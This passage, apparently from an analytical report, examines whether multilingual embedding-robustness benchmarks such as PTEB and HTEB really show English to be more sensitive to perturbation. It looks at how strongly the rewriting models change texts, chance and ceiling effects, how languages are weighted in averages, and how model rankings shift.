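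For name recognition, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues simulated keyboard typos, because Wikipedia's misspellings include few names. English scores fell the most in five of the nine models, and there are no results for Hindi. The study's conclusion that English is less robust than other languages is therefore based mainly on language inference, the task with the largest drops.

With the corrected figures, the choice between equal and realistic noise rates also changes which language loses more. If mT5-13B's losses per 1% of words stayed the same at the highest rates that the experts accepted in flight requests, Hindi would lose about 2.8 points at 5% noise ($5 \times 0.55$) and German about 6.9 at 20% ($20 \times 0.35$). German users would see the larger drop even though each German typo does less harm. This is only an illustration, since it mixes two studies and two kinds of text, but it shows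 why a reported drop is hard to use without the amount of noise.

### How much a language model rewrites

Paraphrases and summaries have no typo rate to equalise. In PTEB and HTEB, Gemma gets much the same instruction for every language, and it decides how much to change. The effect of that decision is visible in English, where Frank and Afli had a second model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite the same texts for three embedding models:

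| Rewriting | Length relative to original, Gemma | Length relative to original, Qwen | Drop, Gemma | Drop, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.93 | 0.97 | 3.95 | 2.32 |
| Backtranslation | 0.94 | 0.97 | 2.96 | 4.40 |
| Style change | 1.07 | 1.05 | 5.85 | 3.12 |
| Expansion | 4.32 | 1.93 | 3.90 | 2.73 |
| Summarisation | 0.37 | 0.63 | 6.36 | 1.32 |
| Summarised expansion | 1.08 | 1.08 | 6.16 | 3.98 |

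Summarisation shows the effect best. Gemma's summaries keep 37% of the words and lower scores by 6.36 points, while Qwen's keep 63% and lower them by 1.32. Whether these embedding models seem fragile when users shorten their text therefore depends on which model wrote the test summaries.

Length alone is a poor measure of a perturbation's strength, though. Gemma's expansions are more than twice as long as Qwen's but cause a drop only about a point larger, perhaps because an expanded text can keep most of the original information. For summarised expansion, the two models' texts are equally long on average, yet the drops differ by more than 2 points.

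Changing more words also tends to lower scores more. For PTEB, Frank and Afli compared three paraphrasing models on one English similarity dataset. Gemma, whose paraphrases differed most from the originals, caused the largest drop for four of the five embedding models. They chose Gemma partly because it changes so much, which makes sense for a stress test but means that the size of the drop depends partly on their choice of paraphrasing model.

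The overall HTEB drops look similar under the two rewriting models, mainly because translation accounts for most of the total and lowers scores by about the same amount with either model. Without the two translation rewritings, the average drop on the other two axes is 4.9 points with Gemma and 3.0 with Qwen. This 1.9-point difference is about as large as the gap between English and multilingual data on those axes.

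So if Gemma rewrites other languages as gently as Qwen rewrites English, this could account for most or all of that gap, even if English is no more fragile than the other languages. There is no direct evidence that it does. But a language model probably has fewer synonyms and sentence patterns available in Zulu than in English, so it would have fewer ways to reword a headline without repeating it.

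### Faulty paraphrases and timid ones

A rewriting model can fail in two ways, and they distort the drop in opposite directions. If it gets the meaning wrong, the embedding model loses points for correctly placing the new text somewhere else. If it barely changes the text, there is hardly anything to be robust against. For a metric such as accuracy, which averages over texts, the measured drop is roughly

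$$D = p\,d + w\,d_w$$

where $p$ is the share of texts properly reworded, $d$ the drop on those texts, $w$ the share with the wrong meaning and $d_w$ the drop on those. The remaining texts come back unchanged and add nothing. Suppose a model loses 4 points on properly reworded text in every language, and 30 points where the meaning is wrong:

| Invented language | Properly reworded | Wrong meaning | Unchanged | Measured drop |
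|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| B | 87% | 13% | 0% | 7.4 |
| C | 75% | 0% | 25% | 3.0 |

The model is equally robust in all three languages, but B's drop looks more than twice as large as C's.

Row B is modelled on Hausa. Frank and Afli checked Gemma's paraphrases in eight languages other than English by having people rate their similarity to the originals on a scale from 0 to 5, with 50 paraphrases per language and two ratings per paraphrase. The mean ratings were 4.43 for Arabic, 4.40 for German and Turkish, 4.16 for Russian, 4.01 for Spanish, 3.91 for Swahili, 3.78 for French and 3.34 for Hausa. All eight exceeded the threshold of 3 that the researchers had set in advance.

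A mean rating doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Hausa's median rating was 4, the same as for French and Spanish, but 13% of its pairs were rated 0. Most of Gemma's Hausa paraphrases seem fine, but a few fail completely. Only 70% of the Hausa pairs were rated 3 or higher, compared with 84% in both Swahili and French.

French did worse than Turkish despite having plenty of training text, which suggests that some of the differences come from the raters, since each language had its own. Frank and Afli included control pairs to catch careless raters, and they rejected one Arabic rater who got these wrong and whose other ratings were more than 2 points below those of the other Arabic raters. Small differences between languages therefore mean little, but rater differences are less likely to explain Hausa's zeros.

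Faulty paraphrases in languages like Hausa would inflate the multilingual drops. Since those drops are already smaller than the English ones, removing the faulty texts would widen the gap and strengthen the view that English-only tests overstate sensitivity. The effect may be modest, because PTEB's Hausa task is grouping news stories by topic, and a paraphrase can get a story's details wrong without changing its topic.

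However, a high rating does not show that a paraphrase changed much, because a rater should also give a 5 to an exact copy of the text. Arabic's 4.43 might therefore mean that Gemma paraphrases Arabic very well or that it changes very little, and only the first would make the Arabic test as strong as the English one.

HTEB's raters judged, from 1 to 5, how well the new text carried out the intended change while keeping the meaning, so an unchanged text should score badly. English averaged 4.09 and Spanish 4.03, which suggests that Gemma rewrites about equally well in both. Paraphrases scored about the same (4.07 and 4.10), but Spanish was weaker on backtranslation (3.63 against 4.10) and style change (3.63 against 3.95). The Spanish study was small, with 20 texts for each of these types of rewriting compared with 100 in English. Spanish also appears in only two of HTEB's 13 multilingual datasets,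 so the Spanish ratings are weak evidence of how well Gemma rewrites Zulu or Odia.

For English, there is decent evidence that the drops do not come mainly from bad rewriting. Frank and Afli compared how far each text's vector moved with the quality ratings. For most rewritings the correlation was only about −0.2, so vectors moved a lot even when people thought the rewriting was good. Backtranslation was the exception, at −0.47. More than 5% of the backtranslated texts were identical to the originals, so their vectors did not move at all.

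Frank and Afli found that paraphrasing changed the similarity ratings of 12% of pairs by more than a point, compared with 4% for summarised expansion. Much of this apparent damage to the correct answers may be ordinary disagreement between ratings. When the original sentences in the 50 pairs used to test paraphrasing were rated again, the new ratings differed from the dataset's official ones by 0.79 points on average, and by more than a point for 18% of pairs. Paraphrasing shifted the ratings by 0.65 points on average. The comparison is imperfect because the same people rated the original and paraphrased versions, while the official ratings came from others. The study covers only one English dataset.

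### Missing figures on strength by language

A model may seem robust in a language only because Gemma changed the text very little. Ruling this out requires knowing how much Gemma changed the text in each language, which neither benchmark reports. PTEB gives the edit distance, the share of words changed, only for its English similarity datasets. HTEB doesn't give edit distance by language, and its figures on text length and error rates come from English texts.

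Gemma's error rates could easily be different in other languages. The 27-billion-parameter version used in HTEB returned 1.7% of English texts unchanged and 0.6% in the wrong language. The 12-billion-parameter version used the wrong language 33.4% of the time. If error rates can differ that much between two sizes of one model, low error rates in English are weak evidence that Gemma follows instructions equally well in Amharic.

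Publishing edit distances by language would help, since a very low figure for Zulu would show that the paraphrases changed too little. But an equal edit distance would not prove equal strength, for the same reason that an equal typo rate doesn't. Replacing "houses" with "homes" in "from your houses" changes one of three words in English, but the Turkish phrase is a single word, so the same replacement counts as changing all of it. Japanese has no spaces between words, so its edit distance would also depend on the software that splits the text.

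## Whether the gap holds on the same sentences and from equal starting scores

Even if perturbations were equally strong in every language, the drops in score would not be comparable, because most tests use different texts for each language and embedding models often start from a lower score outside English. We can correct for the starting score and look at the few tests that use the same sentences in two languages.

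### Room to fall

A model that scores poorly in a language has few points to lose. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25, so a model that scores 30 can lose only about 5 points however badly typos damage the text, while a model that scores 90 can lose 65. The distance between a model's score and this floor is its headroom, and too little headroom causes floor effects.

The relative drop corrects for headroom only if the floor is zero. Otherwise the drop should be measured from the chance level $c$, the score that guessing would get:

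$$\text{drop from chance} = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0 - c}$$

If a perturbation destroys a fixed share of what a model achieves beyond guessing, this formula gives that share whatever the starting score.

In PTEB's clustering tests, paraphrasing lowered Qwen3-Embedding-8B's score from 55.51 to 50.03 on English newsgroup posts and from 25.49 to 24.42 on news in 16 languages, mostly African. The English drop is about 5 times as large when measured in points, but about 2.4 times as large when measured as a percentage of the starting score.

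Clustering has no obvious chance level, but it is above zero, because even a random grouping matches the true topics a little. For $N$ texts in $k$ topics of equal size, the V-measure of a random grouping is roughly

$$c \approx 100 \cdot \frac{(k-1)^2}{2N\ln k}$$

With seven topics, this gives about 2 points for 400 texts and 9 points for 100. Frank and Afli do not report chance levels, so the table includes several possible values.

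| Measure | English newsgroups | Mostly African news |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in points | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Relative drop (chance level 0) | 10% | 4% |
| Drop from a chance level of 5 | 11% | 5% |
| Drop from a chance level of 10 | 12% | 7% |
| Drop from a chance level of 15 | 14% | 10% |

The English drop is five times as large in points, but only 1.3 times as large as a share of the score above a chance level of 15. The chance level for the African news probably couldn't be much higher than that, since the weakest model tested, EmbeddingGemma, scored 15.5 on the paraphrased texts. The African drop is also uncertain by about 0.6 points, because it is an average of six runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the true drop were 0.6 points larger and the chance level were 15, the model would lose 16% of its above-chance score on the African news, more than in English.

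However, a model with a low starting score can still lose a large share of it. Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct started at 24.8 on the same African news, almost level with Qwen3, and lost 3.7 points. That is 15% of its score, a larger share than any of the five models lost on the English newsgroups. Qwen3 could have lost more than it did, so its low starting score explains only part of the contrast.

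Chance levels make a bigger difference in classification, where PTEB's English and multilingual drops are furthest apart. The English task is to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The multilingual task is to decide whether a product review contains a counterfactual statement, such as "I wish I had loved this". Guessing would be right about 1% of the time on the English task and, if both answers are equally common, 50% on the multilingual one.

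| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Original | Paraphrased | Drop | Relative drop | Drop from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages (English) | 92.85 | 86.77 | 6.1 | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Product reviews (English, German, Japanese) | 89.83 | 87.04 | 2.8 | 3.1% | 7.0% |

English loses more than twice as many points, but slightly less as a share of its score above chance, which is 50. If one answer is more common than the other, always giving that answer would score above 50, and the multilingual share lost would be even higher when measured from that baseline.

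HTEB uses both datasets in English, so its results suggest that this difference comes from the task rather than the language. Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small started at about 92 on each dataset, then lost 12.5 points on the bank messages and only 3.9 on the reviews. F2LLM-v2-4B lost 4.8 and 2.9 points, respectively. Models seem to lose more points under rewriting on a test with 77 possible answers because there are more ways to be wrong, even when the language and starting score are about the same.

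### The same sentences in English and German

HTEB includes one test that avoids most of these problems. Frank and Afli had Gemma translate STS-B, an English similarity dataset, into German, and a native speaker checked a selection of the translations. They applied HTEB's rewritings to both versions and tested the same 11 embedding models on each. Both versions have the same sentence pairs and human similarity ratings, and the chance score is zero in both because the metric is a correlation. In the table, each group's relative drop is calculated from the group's average scores.

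| Embedding models | Original, English | Original, German | Drop, English | Drop, German | Relative drop, English | Relative drop, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small | 94.8 | 90.2 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 11.8% | 8.4% |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 87.3 | 83.8 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.6 | 83.6 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.2% | 10.2% |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 72.5 | 70.7 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
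| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.5 | 90.3 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 10.5% | 7.8% |
| Average, these five multilingual models | 85.5 | 83.7 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Average, six English-only models | 86.3 | 70.4 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 24.1% | 19.5% |
| Average, all 11 | 85.9 | 76.5 | 14.9 | 10.2 | 17.3% | 13.3% |

English scores fall more on average than German scores in every group, by both measures. However, the 4.7-point gap across all models is a poor guide because about five-sixths of it comes from the models that Frank and Afli class as English-only. These models handle only English well, so they start 16 points lower on the German translations and their scores have less room to fall.

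The five multilingual models start from nearly equal scores in English and German, and the gap between their losses in the two languages is only 1.6 points. Qwen3 is the clearest evidence against a floor effect, since it starts higher in German than in English and still loses less in German. But five models are too few for much confidence. If each model were equally likely to lose more in either language, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least four of them would lose more in English.

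E5-Mistral is the exception among the five, dropping 0.7 points more in German than in English. NV-Embed-v2, from the English-only group, also loses slightly more in German (11.3 points against 11.1 in English, or 13.5% against 12.7%). For these two models, an English test would slightly understate sensitivity in German.

### Gemma's German and the Language axis

The German version has its own weakness because Gemma wrote both the German sentences and their paraphrases. People wrote the English sentences, so paraphrasing them replaces a person's wording with Gemma's. The German sentences are already in Gemma's wording, so paraphrasing them may change them less. Gemma may also have translated unusual English words into common German ones, leaving fewer distinctive words for a paraphrase to remove. Either effect would make the German drop smaller even if German is no easier for the embedding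 models.

Translation errors could also shrink the German drop. If a mistranslated sentence no longer fits its human rating, the model scores badly on it even before the perturbation, so its score has less room to fall. The multilingual models' high German scores suggest that such errors are rare.

TensorFlow's *stsb multi mt*, a set of DeepL translations of STS-B that includes German, could help separate Gemma's two roles. If Gemma's rewritings also lowered scores less on DeepL's German than on the original English, Gemma's familiarity with its own text could not be the reason. A human translation would be better, since DeepL's German is still machine-written.

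The totals also include HTEB's Language axis, and Frank and Afli do not break the German results down by axis. This matters because translation probably lowers scores more when the original text is in English. The axis counts for a third of the total, so a Language drop 4.9 points larger in English than in German would produce the whole 1.6-point gap. That difference is large but not implausible, since these five models lost an average of 7.2 points on this axis across HTEB's English datasets. The German test therefore cannot show whether paraphrases and changes of length do more harm in English.

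### STS17 is mostly half English

PTEB avoids that problem because it only paraphrases, and its STS17 results look like a second matched test. Qwen3-Embedding-8B drops 3.59 points from 92.19 in English and 3.11 points from 83.35 on the multilingual version. The relative drops are even closer, at 3.9% and 3.7%.

The multilingual version contains a lot of English, however. MTEB's *sts17-crosslingual-sts* divides the dataset into 11 subsets:

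| Languages of the two sentences | Subsets |
|---|---|
| Both English | 1 |
| English and another language (Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Spanish or Turkish) | 7 |
| Both Arabic, both Spanish or both Korean | 3 |

Frank and Afli do not list Korean among the languages they used from this dataset, which leaves only two subsets without English. If they used the other ten subsets in full, 45% of the sentences in the multilingual test were in English. Because the first test was also in English, this overlap would make the close match between the two drops less surprising.

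In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) paired English image captions and asked five people to rate the similarity of each pair. Human translators then put captions into Arabic, Spanish and Turkish, correcting machine translations for the Arabic, and the translated pairs kept the English ratings. Reimers and Gurevych later made the German, French, Italian and Dutch subsets by translating one sentence of each pair in the English test, using Google Translate for French, Italian and Dutch. These four subsets match the English test very closely, but the model has to compare two languages as well as handle the paraphrase.

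That extra task is probably one reason the multilingual score starts 9 points lower. It also means the test mixes two kinds of difficulty. Paraphrasing the English sentence in an English–Turkish pair can lower the score because the model represents the new wording less accurately or because it has aligned that wording less well with Turkish.

The results differ for EmbeddingGemma, the other model with scores on both versions. It started at 82.6 in English and 61.9 on the multilingual version, and its relative drops were 8.9% and 3.5%. Because the two models disagree this much, the multilingual STS17 average is weak evidence about the effect of language. Scores for the Arabic–Arabic and Spanish–Spanish subsets would be more useful, because a tester could compare them with English–English scores without including cross-lingual pairs.

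### Where the ceiling lies

Scores also have an upper limit, because people disagree about how similar two sentences are or which emotion a post expresses, and even a perfect reader would not match every official label. A model that scores 80 on a test with clear labels may therefore be further from the best achievable score than a model that scores 80 on a test with less clear labels.

In *HUME* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), El Assadi, Chung and colleagues measured how well people do on embedding tasks. They gave annotators small samples from 16 MTEB datasets and compared the annotators' scores with those of 13 embedding models on the same items.

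| Task | Language | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | English (4 datasets) | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| Similarity | Arabic | 67.5 | 40.9 |
| Similarity | Russian | 58.7 | 69.5 |
| Classification | English (4 datasets) | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| Classification | Arabic | 95.0 | 77.5 |
| Classification | Russian | 92.5 | 81.2 |
| Classification | Norwegian | 85.0 | 75.0 |

On English, the best models score above people in both tasks. In the other languages, they mostly score below people, for example by 27 points in Arabic similarity. A model's score of 41 in Arabic therefore reflects a real weakness rather than a limit of the test.

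These human scores are too rough to serve as ceilings for each language, and El Assadi and colleagues say that human performance is not an upper bound. Only one person did each non-English task, and the similarity samples had 30 to 50 pairs. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the Arabic human score runs from about 49 to 80. The Russian similarity dataset is faulty, and El Assadi and colleagues recommend replacing it, so the low human score on it is weak evidence about Russian.

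The dataset probably matters more than the language. The best scores in Arabic vary by dataset, as they do in English. On STS17's short Arabic captions, the best model that Reimers and Gurevych trained scored 79.6, almost twice the best Arabic similarity score in HUME.

For relative drops, the height of the ceiling does not matter directly. If we express both scores as a share of the human score $h$, then $h$ cancels out:

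$$\frac{S_0/h - S_1/h}{S_0/h} = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}$$

It does matter for drops in points, because a 3-point loss is 3.6% of the human score on HUME's English similarity tests and 4.4% on its Arabic one. It also matters if models score above people for the wrong reasons. On a dataset of English posts labelled by emotion, people got 45.8% right and often disagreed with each other, while the best model got 87.1%. El Assadi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce patterns in the labels that have little to do with understanding. A paraphrase could remove the wording behind such a pattern, and the model would then lose points that a careful reader would not have scored.

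This could account for part of the English drop on STS-B. After the rewritings, Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small scores 83.6 there, close to the human average of 83.1 on HUME's English similarity tests. The human average comes from small samples across several datasets, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about reading an 11-point drop as a loss of understanding.

Rewriting could also lower the ceiling by making sentences vaguer or changing their meaning. Frank and Afli collected human ratings for STS-B pairs, which offer some evidence on this for English. The table shows how far their ratings were from the official ones on average.

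| Rewriting | Original pairs | Rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Summarised expansion | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Translation | 0.99 | 1.07 |

People agreed with the official ratings about as well after the rewriting as before it, so a lower ceiling on scores is unlikely to explain why models lose 8 to 15 points on this dataset. The study was small, though. There is no matching study of the German version, so we don't know whether rewriting lowered the ceiling there.

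### What remains once the sentences match

The four models run on both of HTEB's main sets of tests give a rough estimate of how much matching the sentences matters. Their English drop was about three times the multilingual one on the unmatched datasets, but only 1.4 times the German one on STS-B (7.7 points against 5.5). Most of the contrast in the headline figures seems to disappear when the task and sentences are the same.

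Much of the gap is probably due to the type of task. The same four models lost 5.0 points on HTEB's multilingual version of STS17 and 6.2 on the pairs of English and Indian languages, close to their 5.5 on German STS-B. Scores on similarity tests seem to fall by 5 points or more whatever the language, while the average multilingual loss is low because scores on other tasks, such as classifying Zulu news, fall little or not at all. Some of those scores were also low to begin with.

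However, German is a well-supported language, and models may treat it much more like English than they treat Zulu or Odia. The small gap on STS-B does not rule out a large one, in either direction, for a language with less training text. Mudryi and Laba's synonym test, which used captions of the same pictures, found a large gap in the opposite direction: scores dropped almost twice as much in Ukrainian as in English. Their model's starting score was lower in Ukrainian, so a floor effect would have made the Ukrainian drop smaller.

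Language seems to affect sensitivity, but not always in the same direction. Under HTEB's mix of rewritings, English tests probably overstate a good multilingual model's losses on German similarity tests by a point or two, and part of that gap may come from Gemma's translation or the Language axis. Neither PTEB nor HTEB has a Hindi, Swahili or Zulu test that uses the same sentences as an English one, so we can't tell from their averages how much of the difference is due to language.

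## Which languages a multilingual average represents

HTEB's multilingual test covers 42 languages, but eight of them account for about two-thirds of its average score. The other 34, which include most of the African and Indian languages, make up the remaining third. The average drop of 2.04 points therefore depends mainly on languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Polish, and hardly at all on Lingala or Odia.

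### Weights behind a count of 42

Frank and Afli average over 13 multilingual datasets. If each dataset counts equally, and each language counts equally within its dataset, the weight of a language $l$ is

$$w_l = \frac{1}{13}\sum_{d} \frac{1}{L_d}$$

where the sum runs over the datasets $d$ that contain the language and $L_d$ is the number of languages in each. Polish has a dataset to itself, so it carries 1/13 of the average, or 7.7%. Lingala is one of 16 languages in a single news dataset and carries about 0.5%.

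| Language | Number of datasets | Weight of each language |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3 | 10.2% |
| Hindi | 3 | 8.8% |
| Korean | 2 | 8.5% |
| Indonesian | 2 | 8.2% |
| Danish, Japanese, Polish, Zulu | 1 | 7.7% |
| English | 5 | 4.4% |
| French | 3 | 3.3% |
| German, Italian | 2 | 2.8% |
| Spanish | 2 | 1.4% |
| Amharic, Hausa | 2 | 1.0% |
| Bengali, Odia, Tamil | 1 | 0.6% |
| Lingala, Swahili, Yoruba | 1 | 0.5% |

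The sum of the squared weights roughly measures how concentrated the average is. Its inverse is 42 if all 42 languages have equal weight and 1 if a single language has all the weight. For HTEB the inverse is about 16, so the average is about as concentrated as an average over 16 equally weighted languages.

English appears in five of the 13 datasets, and its 4.4% weight is probably too low. Every pair in the dataset for Indian languages includes an English sentence, as do most pairs in STS17. Counting sentences instead of languages raises the weight of English to about 10%, roughly the same as Arabic. The multilingual data being compared with English therefore contains some English itself.

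Even a language with a large weight may be tested on only one kind of task. All of the Polish weight comes from grouping academic texts by topic, and all of the Danish weight from one search task on social media posts. A team can learn little from these results about sentiment classification in either language.

Weighting all 42 languages equally, and assuming that every language in a dataset has that dataset's average drop, raises the multilingual drop for the four models in both sets of tests from 1.5 to about 2.5 points. Most of the increase comes from Indian languages such as Bengali and Tamil, which appear only in the dataset with the largest drop of the 13. The English drop for these models is 5.0 points, so English tests would still overstate sensitivity on average, but by a factor of about two instead of three. This estimate is rough because Frank and Afli do not report drops for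 each language.

### How an average hides a large drop

Suppose a model loses 2 points in every language except one, where it loses 20. The extra 18 points raise the average drop by 18 times that language's weight:

| Language that loses 20 points | Weight | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.00 |
| Lingala | 0.48% | 2.09 |
| Hausa | 1.03% | 2.19 |
| German | 2.78% | 2.50 |
| Polish | 7.69% | 3.38 |

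A reader could not tell from an average of 2.09 that the model had become nearly useless in Lingala. Even if its Lingala score fell from 100 to 0, the average would fall by less than half a point. The score for the news dataset would drop by 3.1 points instead of 2, but a reader could easily attribute the difference to chance.

F2LLM-v2-4B lost 13.1 points on pairs of English and Indian languages, but its average over all 13 datasets fell by only 2.3 points. The loss on those pairs accounts for 1.0 of the 2.3. On the other 12 datasets, the model lost 1.4 points on average, partly because its score for Arabic reranking rose from 76.6 to 81.3. The 13.1-point loss is also an average, over 12 Indian languages, so the loss in one of them could be much larger.

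Larger benchmarks have the same problem. In *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) found that 798 of the 1,037 languages in the data behind MTEB's multilingual leaderboard had only one dataset. By contrast, English has 290 tasks in the full MMTEB collection.

The way Enevoldsen and colleagues chose MMTEB's multilingual subset also favours including many languages over giving each one much weight. They removed tasks whose scores they could predict from other tasks, but kept any task whose removal would have eliminated a language from a task category. A language can therefore be included with only one dataset, which may be a human translation from English with the English labels carried over. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that this could favour models trained on English or translated text.

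### Absent, rare and untested languages

The term "low-resource" covers languages in quite different situations, and a small drop in score means something different in each.

Some languages are absent from a model's training. Zulu, for example, is not on the list of languages that Paraphrase-Multilingual-MPNet supports. In such a language, the model can use little except names, loanwords and similarities to languages it was trained on. If perturbing the text lowers its score only slightly, the reason may be that the score was already low (a floor effect).

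Other languages are present in the training data but rare. The model may do reasonably well on clean text in these languages, which leaves room for its performance to drop, but have seen few synonyms or misspellings, which makes a drop more likely. Mudryi and Laba's Ukrainian captions fit this description, since the drop shrank when they trained the model on more Ukrainian. English tests probably understate sensitivity most often in languages like this, but there is too little evidence to confirm it.

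A language can also be well covered in training but have no suitable test. It then has zero weight in the average, so the average doesn't reflect its sensitivity. According to *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025), MMTEB has no suitable tests of hate-speech detection or emotion classification for any African language.

Missing tests are common even in Europe. In *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models*, published in August 2026, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026) looked at 12 Slavic languages and eight types of task, which makes 96 combinations. They treated two datasets as redundant if models' scores on them had a correlation above 0.9. Their results add up as follows:

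| Datasets available | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 38 |
| One | 35 |
| Several, but all redundant | 6 |
| At least two that are not redundant | 17 |

About three-quarters of the combinations have one dataset or none. Only Polish and Russian have any data for semantic textual similarity, the task behind the English–German comparison on STS-B, so nobody could repeat that comparison in Czech or Ukrainian with this collection. Ukrainian has data for only three of the eight tasks (clustering, retrieval and matching translations).

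Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also give each combination an Evidence Strength Score:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\min\left(\frac{n}{5},1\right) + \frac{q}{n} + R + C\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of datasets and $q$ is the number of groups left after merging redundant ones. $R$ is 1 if there are at least two groups, so that different ways of combining scores could give different rankings. $C$ is 1 if one dataset can also be swapped for a redundant one to see whether the ranking changes. Polish classification has four datasets in four groups, so it scores (0.8 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.70. Slovene classification has one dataset and scores 0.30.

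The formula can give a language with more datasets a lower score, although an extra dataset can hardly weaken the evidence. Slovak classification has two redundant datasets and scores 0.23, less than Slovene with one. The number of datasets and groups is easier to interpret than the score. Averaged over all eight tasks, with missing tasks counted as zero, the score ranges from 0.49 for Russian to about 0.10 for Bosnian.

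### Small and large models on low-resource languages

In early 2025, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct, a 560-million-parameter model built on XLM-RoBERTa, did better on low-resource languages than two models more than ten times its size. The larger models, GritLM-7B and E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, are both built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral. The smaller model's advantage was clearest in languages with fewer than 300 million speakers.

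Enevoldsen and colleagues think pretraining is the likely reason. Mistral's pretraining text is mostly English, while XLM-RoBERTa's covers 100 languages. The later training of all three embedding models was similarly multilingual. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate pretraining.

Two regional benchmarks can show whether the same pattern holds for a newer large model. AfriMTEB, by Uemura and colleagues, has 38 datasets in 59 languages. *SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat and colleagues, 2025) has 169 datasets in ten Southeast Asian languages, 120 of them written by native speakers. The table gives average scores on clean text.

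| Benchmark | Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct | GritLM-7B | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMTEB, multilingual | 63.2 | 60.9 | – |
| MMTEB, Europe | 62.2 | 63.0 | – |
| MMTEB, India | 70.2 | 60.2 | – |
| AfriMTEB | 61.3 | 51.8 | 50.5 |
| SEA-BED | 78.9 | – | 77.3 |

On African languages, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores almost 11 points below the small model and slightly below GritLM-7B. Its gap with the small model depends heavily on the task. The gap is about 37 points on matching translations (48.4 against 85.8) but about 4 points on retrieval (69.9 against 74.1). A team building a search engine would care much more about the retrieval gap.

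The two models score similarly on Southeast Asian languages. Qwen3 is slightly ahead in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, the languages with the most datasets, and behind in the other seven. It trails most in Lao, where it scores 78.2 and the other model scores 83.9. Ponwitayarat and colleagues conclude that no single model does uniformly well across these languages.

The newest large models look stronger in some languages. In the Slavic study, Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B ranked near the top most consistently across tasks in five of the nine languages with enough coverage to compare, including Serbian and Macedonian. Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct came first in Slovene, Croatian and Slovak. On HTEB's mostly African news, before any rewriting, F2LLM-v2-4B and Jina-Embeddings-v5-Small (both from 2026) scored about 43, compared with 28 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. But the Jina model scored 4 points below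 Qwen3 on Zulu news, so newer or larger models do not always do better in African languages.

Extra training on a region's languages can help a small model without making it larger. Uemura and colleagues trained Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct further on nine African languages, using English sentence pairs and machine translations of them. Its score rose from 62.0 to 63.7 on a test of those nine languages and from 61.3 to 62.4 on the full benchmark, which includes them. The second gain is therefore only partial evidence that the training helped other languages. For Southeast Asian languages, *SEA-LION-Embedding* (2026) reports a 600-million-parameter model that scores 80.0 on SEA-BED, ahead of both the small E5 model and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. A 300-million-parameter version did especially well in Lao and Khmer compared with another model of similar size.

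The 2025 finding therefore still holds for some large models and regions, but it is no longer a general rule. The amount and variety of training text in a language seem to matter more than the number of parameters.

AfriMTEB and SEA-BED test only clean text, so their regional results don't show how sensitive a model is to rewording in those languages. On HTEB's multilingual data, Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct lost 3.6 points, one of the largest drops among the nine models, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B lost 2.3. Multilingual-E5-Large-Instruct, the smaller of the two, could be the better choice for Lao and still be more sensitive to rewording in that language.

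Regional benchmarks also have to choose how to weight languages. Uemura and colleagues average over languages within each task, then over tasks, then over eight task families, so that no language or task dominates. But their reranking family has only one dataset, with two African languages, so each of these languages accounts for about 6% of the total score through that dataset alone. Matching translations contributes about 0.2% for each of its 59 languages. Their smaller version of the benchmark largely avoids this imbalance by using the same nine languages in almost every task.

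### How perturbation changes the ranking of models

A team choosing a model may care more about how models rank than about how far their scores drop. Frank and Afli ranked models on the original and the rewritten texts, and the two rankings agreed more on multilingual data (average Kendall's tau of 0.761) than on English data (0.555).

Tau is calculated from pairs of models. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$. That is about 22% on English data (about 12 of the 55 pairs among 11 models) and 12% on multilingual data (about 4 of the 36 pairs among nine models).

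| Axis | Tau on English data | Tau on multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical/Stylistic | 0.742 | 0.816 |
| Length | 0.619 | 0.637 |
| Language | 0.373 | 0.658 |
| All three | 0.555 | 0.761 |

Most of the difference comes from the Language axis, where the English-only models fall far down the ranking. For paraphrases and changes of length, rankings are only slightly more stable on multilingual data. Expansion disrupts the multilingual rankings more than any other single rewriting, with a tau of 0.439, compared with 0.486 on English data. A team whose users write long, detailed queries in several languages should therefore not rely on a ranking made with short queries.

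Chance explains little of the reordering. When Frank and Afli compared the three runs of the same rewritings with each other, tau was 0.907 on English data and 0.941 on multilingual data.

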